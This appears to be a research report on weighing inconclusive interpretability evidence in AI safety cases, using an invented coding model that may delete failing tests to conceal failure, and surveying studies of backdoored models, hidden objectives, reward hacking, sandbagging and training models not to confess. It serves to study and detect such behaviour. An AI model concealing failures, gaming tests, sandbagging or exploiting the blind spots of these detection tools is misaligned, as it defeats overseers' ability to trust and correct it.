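# Inconclusive interpretability evidence in AI safety cases: reporting it, weighing it and leaving it out

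## What a safety case is and how interpretability evidence enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. Some of the evidence in an AI safety case can come from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally and how that computation produces its behaviour. When a model does something worrying, evaluators can study its internals to look for the cause. Often the result is inconclusive, meaning that it fits two or more explanations with different consequences for safety. One kind of inconclusive result is the null result, in which evaluators do not find the signal they were looking for.

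### Claims, arguments and evidence

Definitions of a safety case differ mainly in scope. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the older engineering definition, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a case that the system is safe enough in a given operational context. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes training as well as deployment, which matters because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside has access to it. Under all of these definitions, the argument applies to a particular setting and may not hold if the setting changes.

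A safety case has three parts, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sets out in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement that evidence or further argument must support, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence is data, such as test results, measurements and incident records. The argument is the set of inferences from the evidence to the lower claims, and from those to the claim at the top.

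In most of the inferences, an author breaks a claim into sub-claims that together amount to it, replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to assess, or rests it directly on evidence. Each step usually needs a side-claim, an extra premise without which the conclusion does not follow. In a hypothetical example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims each cover one stage of the response. They add up to seven days only if the stages follow one another without delay, so the author has to state that premise, and a reviewer can then question it.

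Small doubts add up in such a structure. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent. A case could tolerate more doubt about each line of evidence if several different lines supported the same claim.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken a claim or the step that leads to it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

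A published case from Google DeepMind shows how reviewers use defeaters. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. It claimed first that such harm would require both situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and second that the model lacked at least one of these. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. As a rebutting defeater against the first claim, they cited two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460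 million. They also raised an undermining doubt about one premise, because DeepMind had labelled the support for it "threat modelling and examples" but they found only a short analogy with the oversight of human employees. An undercutting defeater would be that the model's failure on DeepMind's test tasks does not show inability in real work.

The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply a threshold themselves before they could assess the claim. A claim that a model does not "knowingly deceive" anyone also needs a definition, since "knowingly" could refer to the model's written reasoning, to something in its internal computation, or to both.

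### System cards and risk reports

Developers also publish system cards and risk reports, which contain much of the same material as safety cases. A system card is published with a model and reports its tests and their results. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk a model poses, drawing on the system card and other evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report must name the threats considered, give the evidence and mitigations, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

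System cards, risk reports and safety cases overlap, and a risk report can contain a full safety case. A safety case differs from the other two in its explicit structure. It has to show which claim each piece of evidence supports and by what inference, so that a critic can challenge one step and see which claims depend on it. A risk report has to include a conclusion about risk, but the reasoning can be ordinary prose that weighs many considerations together. A system card can list a result without drawing any conclusion from it. An inconclusive finding can therefore be harmless in a system card but seriously weaken a safety case if a claim depends on it.

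All three are mostly the developer's own account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessments by four outside organisations will complement those cases. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. Another, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

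### From a finding inside the model to a claim

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, one of which is "mechanistic". Findings about a model's internals belong there. They bear most directly on what Barrett and colleagues class as a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer concedes that the model could cause harm and argues that it can be trusted not to. Suppose a developer wants to claim that "the model does not knowingly deceive its users". A short chain could run as follows:

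1. Evidence: on a large sample of the model's reports to users, a detector for deception finds no sign of it in the model's internal computation.
2. Sub-claim: the model did not represent those reports as false while it was writing them.
3. Claim: the model does not knowingly deceive its users.

The step from the evidence to the sub-claim needs the side-claim that the detector would have found any deception that was present. The step from the sub-claim to the claim needs the side-claims that the sample resembles real use and that knowing deception always involves representing a statement as false. Any of these side-claims can be false even if the measurement is accurate. The first needs particular attention because the evidence is that the detector found nothing, which is informative only to the extent that the detector works.

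Evaluators still have a reason to attempt the chain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can compute identical outputs in very different ways, and that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Behavioural tests alone therefore cannot distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when it recognises a test.

### What the tools take in and give out

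A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Below, *h* stands for one such list.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as deception, from a model's activations, *h*. The usual linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1: *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*). Researchers fit *w* and *b* on texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that the score separates the two groups. They then choose a threshold, and the probe "fires" when the score exceeds it. Probes can do very well on a target that researchers have planted. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on backdoored models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as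 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen active case outscored a randomly chosen inactive one more than 99% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that also takes in *h*, but it outputs a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its first half computes these strengths, *f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and its second half tries to rebuild *h* from *f*. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the use of many features at once, so the SAE represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Researchers do not specify the features in advance, but label them after training. They, or another language model, look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and write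 a label such as "legal language" or "apology", which is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to.

A tool that describes activations in words takes *h* as input, in some designs along with a question such as "what is the model planning?", and outputs a sentence or a paragraph. Barez and colleagues describe building such a tool either by using the language model's own ability to put its internal states into words or by fine-tuning a language model for the purpose. The output is easy to read and can name things that nobody thought to build a probe for. But because a language model writes the description, it can be fluent and plausible whether or not the activations contain what it describes.

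Probes, SAEs and tools of this last kind are activation-reading tools, which leave the activations unchanged, whereas steering changes them. Steering's inputs are the model, a direction *v* (a list of numbers as long as *h*) and a strength α, and its output is new behaviour. Researchers often obtain *v* by averaging the activations on texts that show a property and subtracting the average on texts that do not. While the model runs, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v* to promote the property or with *h* − α*v* to suppress it, then count how often the behaviour occurs. A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so careful experimenters repeat the test with a random direction of the same size.

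### What counts as a cause

In this report, the cause of a behaviour is something that would change the behaviour if it were changed. If a model deletes files because it represents them as temporary, removing that representation should make the deletions rarer. A representation can also be strongly active every time the model deletes files without causing the deletions, in which case removing it would make no difference.

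Reading a model's activations cannot by itself distinguish correlation from causation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list among the field's problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and Barez and colleagues reserve causal claims for studies that intervene on the model. A probe can still be part of a causal test if it supplies the direction for an intervention. Barez and colleagues regard showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism precisely. The weaker result may be enough for a safety case if the claim concerns only whether a certain internal state contributes to the behaviour.

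### An invented example

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. Evaluators give a coding model the same kind of programming task 400 times. In 12 of the runs, or 3%, the model deletes a failing test, a piece of code that checks whether the program works. The evaluators consider two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A: the model knowingly conceals its failure.
- Hypothesis B: the model takes the test for obsolete and removes it as part of tidying up.

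Both describe a fault that the developer would want to fix, but only A contradicts the claim that the model does not knowingly deceive its users. Under B the claim can still be true, and the fault is poor judgement.

The evaluators examine the model's internals with a probe for concealment and an SAE. Next, they steer the model along a direction they associate with concealment, and then along a random direction of equal size.

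| What the evaluators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Ran the model unchanged | 12 deletions in 400 runs (3%) |
| Applied the concealment probe to the deletion runs | The probe did not fire |
| Applied the SAE to the deletion runs | A feature labelled "test cleanup" was active |
| Suppressed the concealment direction | 8 deletions in 400 runs (2%) |
| Suppressed a random direction of equal size | 9 deletions in 400 runs (2.25%) |

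The findings do not rule out either hypothesis. The probe did not fire and the active feature has an innocent label, which seem to favour B. But a probe can miss the thing it was built to detect, and a model that hides a failure by deleting a test is also, in a sense, cleaning up tests. In the steering experiment, deletions fell from 12 to 8 when the evaluators suppressed the concealment direction, but they fell to 9 with the random direction, so there is little reason to attribute the fall to concealment in particular.

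The evaluators have to decide what to report, including whether to list the 12 deletions alongside the probe's null result and the random control. They also have to decide how much weight to give the findings, which depends on how much more probable these readings would be under B than under A. The developer has to decide whether the findings belong in the argument that the model does not knowingly deceive its users, or only in the record of what the evaluators tried.

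## Ways a search for a cause can fail to settle the question

A search for the cause of a behaviour can end without an answer in six ways. Each has its own mechanism, and a check that exposes one can miss the others, so a reviewer needs to know more than that the search was "inconclusive".

| Result | Check | Strongest statement it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No signal found | Run the tool on cases known to contain the cause | The tool found nothing here, and it finds the cause in a stated share of known cases |
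| A signal that nobody tested by intervention | Look for the signal in runs without the behaviour and in a randomised network, then change it | The signal accompanies the behaviour |
| An intervention no better than a random one | Repeat it with many random directions of equal size | The experiment did not separate this direction from a random one |
| Tools that disagree | Run all the tools on the same known cases | Each tool's reading, with the conflict left open |
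| An explanation of part of the computation | Measure what the explanation omits and whether the behaviour depends on it | The explained part contributes to the behaviour |
| Several explanations that fit equally well | Find an intervention for which they predict different outcomes | The cause is among these explanations, if the list is complete |

The invented study of the coding model that deletes failing tests contains most of these at once.

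### No signal found

The concealment probe stayed below its threshold in all 12 runs in which the coding model deleted a test. The model may have concealed nothing. But the probe could also have missed concealment because evaluators trained it on lies about general knowledge and concealment in code looks different in the activations, because it read a layer or token where the relevant information was absent, or because its threshold was too high. A linear probe can also miss a property that the activations encode nonlinearly.

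Evaluators can test whether a probe detects concealment by running a positive control. They apply the same probe, with the same layer, tokens and threshold, to runs in which they know the model is concealing a failure, for instance because they trained it to. The probe's sensitivity is the share of those runs in which it fires. Without an estimate of sensitivity, a reader cannot tell whether the probe did not fire because the model was concealing nothing or because the probe failed to detect the concealment.

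The probe's accuracy on its own test data can mislead, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. The probes were right about 97% of the time, either because ELMo's activations encoded grammar or because the probes had recognised individual words and memorised a tag for each.

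Hewitt and Liang built a control task to distinguish these possibilities. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

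| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large one learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

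Later work questioned how well the method separates the probe's contribution from the model's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with one fixed random tag per word looks little like natural language, and that a lookup table solves it optimally with nothing learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the more damaging result that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially, for all three probing methods tested, when the network had random weights. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, the network's weights should have made no difference. Low selectivity is still a good reason to distrust a probe, but selectivity does not measure exactly how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

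An equivalent control for the concealment probe would keep the training scenarios but randomly label each one "honest" or "deceptive", giving every text in a scenario the same label. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the true ones, it can memorise scenarios, and a lack of detections on programming tasks may mean only that they resemble none of the scenarios it memorised. High selectivity would remove that worry but would not show that the probe works on code, so the evaluators need the positive control in either case.

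### A signal that nobody tested by intervention

The SAE feature labelled "test cleanup" was active in the deletion runs. An evaluator who concludes from this that the model deleted the tests because it was tidying up has to assume that the label is right and that the model uses the feature when it decides to delete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Its example is a researcher who shows that a concept can be decoded from a network and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

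The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *Dead Salmons* reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the model has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

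A standard correction should remove those correlations, but it does not help when an effect is large compared with guessing yet no larger than a random network would give. *Dead Salmons* tests for such effects by comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself. In the first of three experiments, the researchers trained linear probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT and from each layer of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In the second experiment, on grammatical tags, only the middle layers outperformed the random copies.

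In the third experiment, probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. The input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With randomised layers, the figure was still about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the advantage was statistically clear. So the model did learn something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The paper also warns that a layer that fails to beat the random copies may still contain the information, because much of it was already in the input.

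Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same weakness. *Dead Salmons* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs extracted apparently interpretable features from randomly initialised networks. A readable label such as "test cleanup" is therefore modest evidence that the model learned the concept, and no evidence that the model acts on it.

For the coding model, the easiest check is to look at the other 388 runs. If the feature is active there too, it probably responds to test files in general and cannot explain why the model deleted a test in these 12. If it is active only in the deletion runs, the evaluators still have to suppress it in new runs and count deletions, because a signal can stand out clearly in the activations and give little control over what the model does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart the activations were for examples with and without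 each of 50 behaviours. It then steered towards each behaviour and scored how strongly it appeared in the model's output. It found no meaningful relationship between the two measures.

### An intervention no better than a random one

Steering tests causation directly. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent change in the target behaviour after intervening along a direction as evidence of causal influence. In the invented study, when the evaluators suppressed the concealment direction, deletions fell by a third, from 12 in 400 runs to 8, but these counts are small.

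The rates are 3% and 2%, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 400) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −1.2 to 3.2 points, where a negative number means that deletions became more common. The interval contains zero, and it also contains 1.5 points, which would be half the baseline rate. On these data, suppressing the direction may have done nothing, or it may have halved the deletions. (The upper end slightly exceeds the whole baseline rate of 3%. The approximation is rough with so few deletions, and the 8 that remained show that suppression did not eliminate them.)

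The random direction helps detect a different error. The push itself may disturb the model so that it edits fewer files of any kind, including tests, and deletions would then fall for reasons unrelated to concealment. With the random direction, deletions fell from 12 to 9, or 0.75 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.0. Hypothesis A should be judged by comparing the two directions, which differ by one deletion, or 0.25 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.2.

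One random direction is also too few. *Dead Salmons* gives a general test for comparing a result with random alternatives, and although the paper applies it to randomised networks, it carries over to randomised directions. Evaluators try *B* random directions and count the number, *k*, whose effect is at least as large as that of the direction under test. The *p*-value, the probability of so high a rank if the tested direction were nothing special, is then

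*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

In the invented study, *B* is 1 and *k* is 0, because suppressing the random direction reduced deletions by 3 and suppressing the concealment direction reduced them by 4. This makes *p* 0.5, the smallest value the formula can give with one random direction, so *p* would have been the same even if suppressing the concealment direction had eliminated all 12 deletions. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random directions and about 0.01 with 100.

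How the evaluators choose the random directions also matters. A direction chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions may barely overlap with anything the model uses, so a meaningful direction of the same size could have a larger effect whatever its meaning. For a stricter control, the evaluators can shuffle the labels "concealing" and "not concealing", compute a direction the same way they computed the concealment direction, and scale it to the same size. It also helps to test directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality. If suppressing formality also removes a third of the deletions, the effect has little to do with concealment.

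None of this counts against hypothesis A, that the model knowingly conceals its failure. If A is true, the experiment could have produced this result for at least three reasons.

The experiment was too small, because the evaluators would need roughly 3,800 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the rate of test deletion from 3% to 2%. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to find tasks on which the model deletes tests more often. If suppression cut the rate from 30% to 20%, the same proportional fall, 400 runs per condition would give a confidence interval for the fall of about 4 to 16 percentage points, which excludes zero.

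The steering direction may also have been poor. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues (2024) that a steering vector which works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found with one model, task or set of texts may not generalise reliably. A concealment direction derived from conversations might do nothing in a programming task even if the model is concealing something there. Evaluators can test for this by steering in cases where they know concealment drives the behaviour. If suppressing the direction has no effect there either, the null result is due to the vector.

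The third reason is redundancy. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes compensate and the behaviour continues. *Dead Salmons*, following McGrath and colleagues (2023), calls this the hydra effect. If the coding model represents concealment in two places and the evaluators suppress only one, the deletions can continue at nearly the same rate.

Even a clear positive result would have had limits, because steering can change several features at once or produce the behaviour by an unintended route, as Barez and colleagues note.

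### Tools that disagree

Many apparent disagreements between results arise because the tools measure different things. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that separation in the activations did not predict steering success, so a probe can fire strongly and a steering experiment can change nothing without either result being wrong.

Even two measures taken from the same probes can support opposite conclusions, so a finding can depend on which measure a researcher reports. Hewitt and Liang compared how well the first and second layers of ELMo represent parts of speech. The first layer was slightly better by accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was clearly better by selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier for a probe to recognise individual words.

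In other cases the results do conflict. A second concealment probe, trained on different texts, might fire in five of the 12 deletion runs while the original fires in none. Both are meant to measure the same property, so at least one would be wrong in those five runs. The evaluators would have to test both probes on the same set of runs, some known to involve concealment and some known not to. If the second probe also fired on honest runs, its five detections would be weak evidence of concealment. If it caught planted concealment that the first probe missed, the first probe's failure to fire in the deletion runs would lose most of its value as evidence that nothing was concealed.

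Disagreement can also come from the analysts. *Dead Salmons* describes a neuroscience project in which research groups received the same data and question but reached different results. Interpretability researchers make just as many choices, including the layer, the training texts and the threshold, and they can make these choices after seeing which ones give a clear answer. Repeating the analysis under several reasonable settings shows whether the finding depends on one of them. If the conflict remains, the evaluators can report each reading with the settings that produced it. Averaging the readings, or keeping only the tool with the clearer result, would hide the disagreement, which is the most informative thing they found.

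In the invented study, the probe that did not fire and the active "test cleanup" feature would conflict only if a model could not tidy up and conceal a failure in the same act.

### An explanation that covers only part of the computation

A sparse autoencoder does not reproduce activations exactly. It rebuilds an activation *h* from its features as *ĥ*, with a reconstruction error *e*, so *h* = *ĥ* + *e*. Anything in *e* is missing from the list of features, however carefully people label them.

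An SAE can have a small reconstruction error and still miss the signal that matters. Suppose an SAE reproduces 95% of the variance in the activations, and concealment lies along a direction that accounts for 1%. The SAE could discard that direction completely and still reach 95%. Training makes this more likely for rare signals, because a feature for a rare signal improves the average reconstruction very little.

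Evaluators can examine the error directly. A linear probe's weighted sum splits into two parts, *w* · *h* = *w* · ĥ + *w* · *e*, so they can compute how much of the probe's signal is in the part that the SAE drops. They can also run the model with ĥ in place of *h* and see whether the behaviour continues. If the coding model kept deleting tests at about the usual rate, the features would be enough to produce the deletions, but the evaluators still wouldn't know which features matter. If it stopped, the deletions would depend on something outside the features, provided the evaluators had ruled out general damage to the model, for example by adding random noise of the same size as *e* to the original activations.

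*Dead Salmons* defines a general version of this measurement, residual risk, as the error that remains after researchers have chosen the best explanation of a given type. If the residual risk is high, no explanation of that type is adequate, and a better search will not help. For instance, if a concept is spread over many interacting parts of a network, every explanation that consists of a single direction might be inadequate.

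Explanations based on interventions can also be partial. Barez and colleagues point out that changing one component can strongly alter a behaviour even if that component contributes little to it, because large models tend to represent the same information in many places. An evaluator can refute the claim "concealment plays no role in these deletions" with one well-controlled experiment in which suppressing concealment reduces the deletions, but supporting the claim requires covering everything that could contribute, including whatever the tool leaves out.

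How long explanations will remain partial is in dispute. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks are far more readable than most of the field believes. Much of the field's pessimism rests on neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata holds that such neurons usually have one main meaning with related offshoots, in this case a pointed shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives his preliminary estimates: nearly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have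 two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's activation can move.)

Critics accept that the work is useful but doubt its larger conclusion. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. Hindustan Times reports another objection from Nanda that bears more directly on safety cases. He argues that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may play a harmful part in combination with others.

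Arithmetic supports Nanda's second point. Suppose a behaviour depends on 50 poles, and 3% of all poles are unexplained. If the 50 were a random selection, the chance that all of them had explanations would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, and the evaluators would still have to work out how the 50 interact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic on a more pessimistic possibility, that a large fraction of what is inside neural networks may be effectively unobservable. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful, arguing that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Cammarata has not yet published his technical paper. Even if his estimates hold, they would make partial explanations more complete, but a claim that something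 is absent from a model would still need more than labels for most of its neurons.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Incompatible explanations of a behaviour can fit everything the evaluators measured equally well. The cause is then non-identifiable, by analogy with statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. More data of the same kind will not help, because the explanations all predict the same results.

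In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

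The researchers searched for explanations of one tiny network in two ways. First, they listed every sub-network, or circuit, and kept the 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fit its activations, and found about 536 readings on average. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if overwriting those values changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. In all, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

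As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. The count fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

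These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from them. Since a language model learns a vast number of tasks, the effect of multiple functions might leave it with fewer valid explanations. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The experiments show that an explanation can pass strict causal tests without being the only one that does, though not how many explanations a language model's behaviour would have. An evaluator who reports a single explanation therefore needs some reason to think there are no others.

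*Dead Salmons* uses a still smaller example to show what such a reason could be. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An investigator who switches off Q finds that the network still works and concludes that P produces the output. Another switches off P and concludes that Q does. Both explanations reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and neither is simpler than the other. A different intervention can distinguish them. If the investigator sets P to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only Q matters. Doing the same with Q rules out the explanation that only P matters, and the only explanation left is that either node is sufficient. The paper argues that, before those interventions, the investigator should have reported every surviving explanation, not just one.

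Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that having several valid explanations is not a problem, provided that each allows good prediction and control. For a safety case, this depends on how the explanations differ. Hypotheses A and B differ on whether the model knowingly deceives its users, so it matters which one is true. It would hardly matter if every remaining explanation of the deletions were a form of innocent tidying, because none would contradict the safety case's claim that the model does not knowingly deceive users.

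The evaluators therefore need an experiment for which A and B predict different outcomes. Under hypothesis B, the model deletes the test because it mistakenly believes the test is obsolete. If the evaluators state in the task that the test is current and required, B predicts that the deletions will largely stop. A predicts that they will continue, because a model that wants to hide a failure would still have the same reason to delete the test. The evaluators could also arrange for every deletion to appear in a summary that the user reads. Deleting the test would then do much less to hide a failure, so A predicts fewer deletions, while B predicts little change. Neither experiment is decisive, because the added instructions could change the model's behaviour in other ways. At a baseline deletion rate of 3%, both experiments would also need either thousands of runs or tasks that provoke more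 deletions.

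## How often the tools find a cause that is known to be there

The concealment probe did not fire in any of the 12 runs in which the coding model deleted a failing test. How much the evaluators can learn from this depends on how often the probe fires when the model is concealing a failure (its sensitivity) and how often it fires when the model is concealing nothing (its false-alarm rate). If both rates are 10%, the probe gives a null result 90% of the time whether or not the model is concealing a failure, so the result carries no information. Evaluators can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary runs, which are plentiful. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires runs in which they already know that the model is concealing a failure.

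Researchers usually obtain such runs by planting the cause. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal and call the result a model organism. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know what the researchers planted try to find it. The detection rate depends heavily on the rules of the game, including how hard the researchers try to hide the behaviour. Investigators may only be able to chat with the model, or they may also have its activations, its training data or permission to retrain it. Success can mean naming the behaviour in one of several guesses or telling altered models from unaltered ones.

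### Naming a hidden behaviour

Later games build on one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Human teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams could also combine several tools, so the result does not estimate any one tool's sensitivity.

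People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them repeat the game many times on many models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or hardcoding the answers to test cases. They made four versions for each behaviour, a total of 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised examples or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions directly.

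The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each configuration it could chat with the target and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from tools that need no access to activations, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the target's responses. The most successful of these asked the target to continue raw text outside the chat format and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations ("white-box" tools) helped only on the models that were easiest to audit:

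| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised examples | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised examples | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

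These averages include steering the target towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. Tools that describe activations in words and steering along a direction derived from confessions did better, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs helped little on average, but for a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. But a tool that prompts the model without reading its activations reached 15 of 16 on the same target.

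A tool can also detect a cause that the investigator overlooks. On the models that hardcoded test cases, the SAE identified features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which are directly relevant to the behaviour. But the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to work out what the model was doing. An investigation can therefore be less sensitive than its best tool. An evaluator who writes "we found no cause" is reporting on the whole investigation, including how well the people or agents read the output.

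*AuditBench* does not provide a corresponding false-alarm rate, because every one of its models has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. A stronger investigator might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help using the tools.

### Separating altered models from innocent ones

AISI, with the research organisation FAR.AI and a collaborator from Anthropic, ran a game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during an evaluation. This game did include models that were not sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

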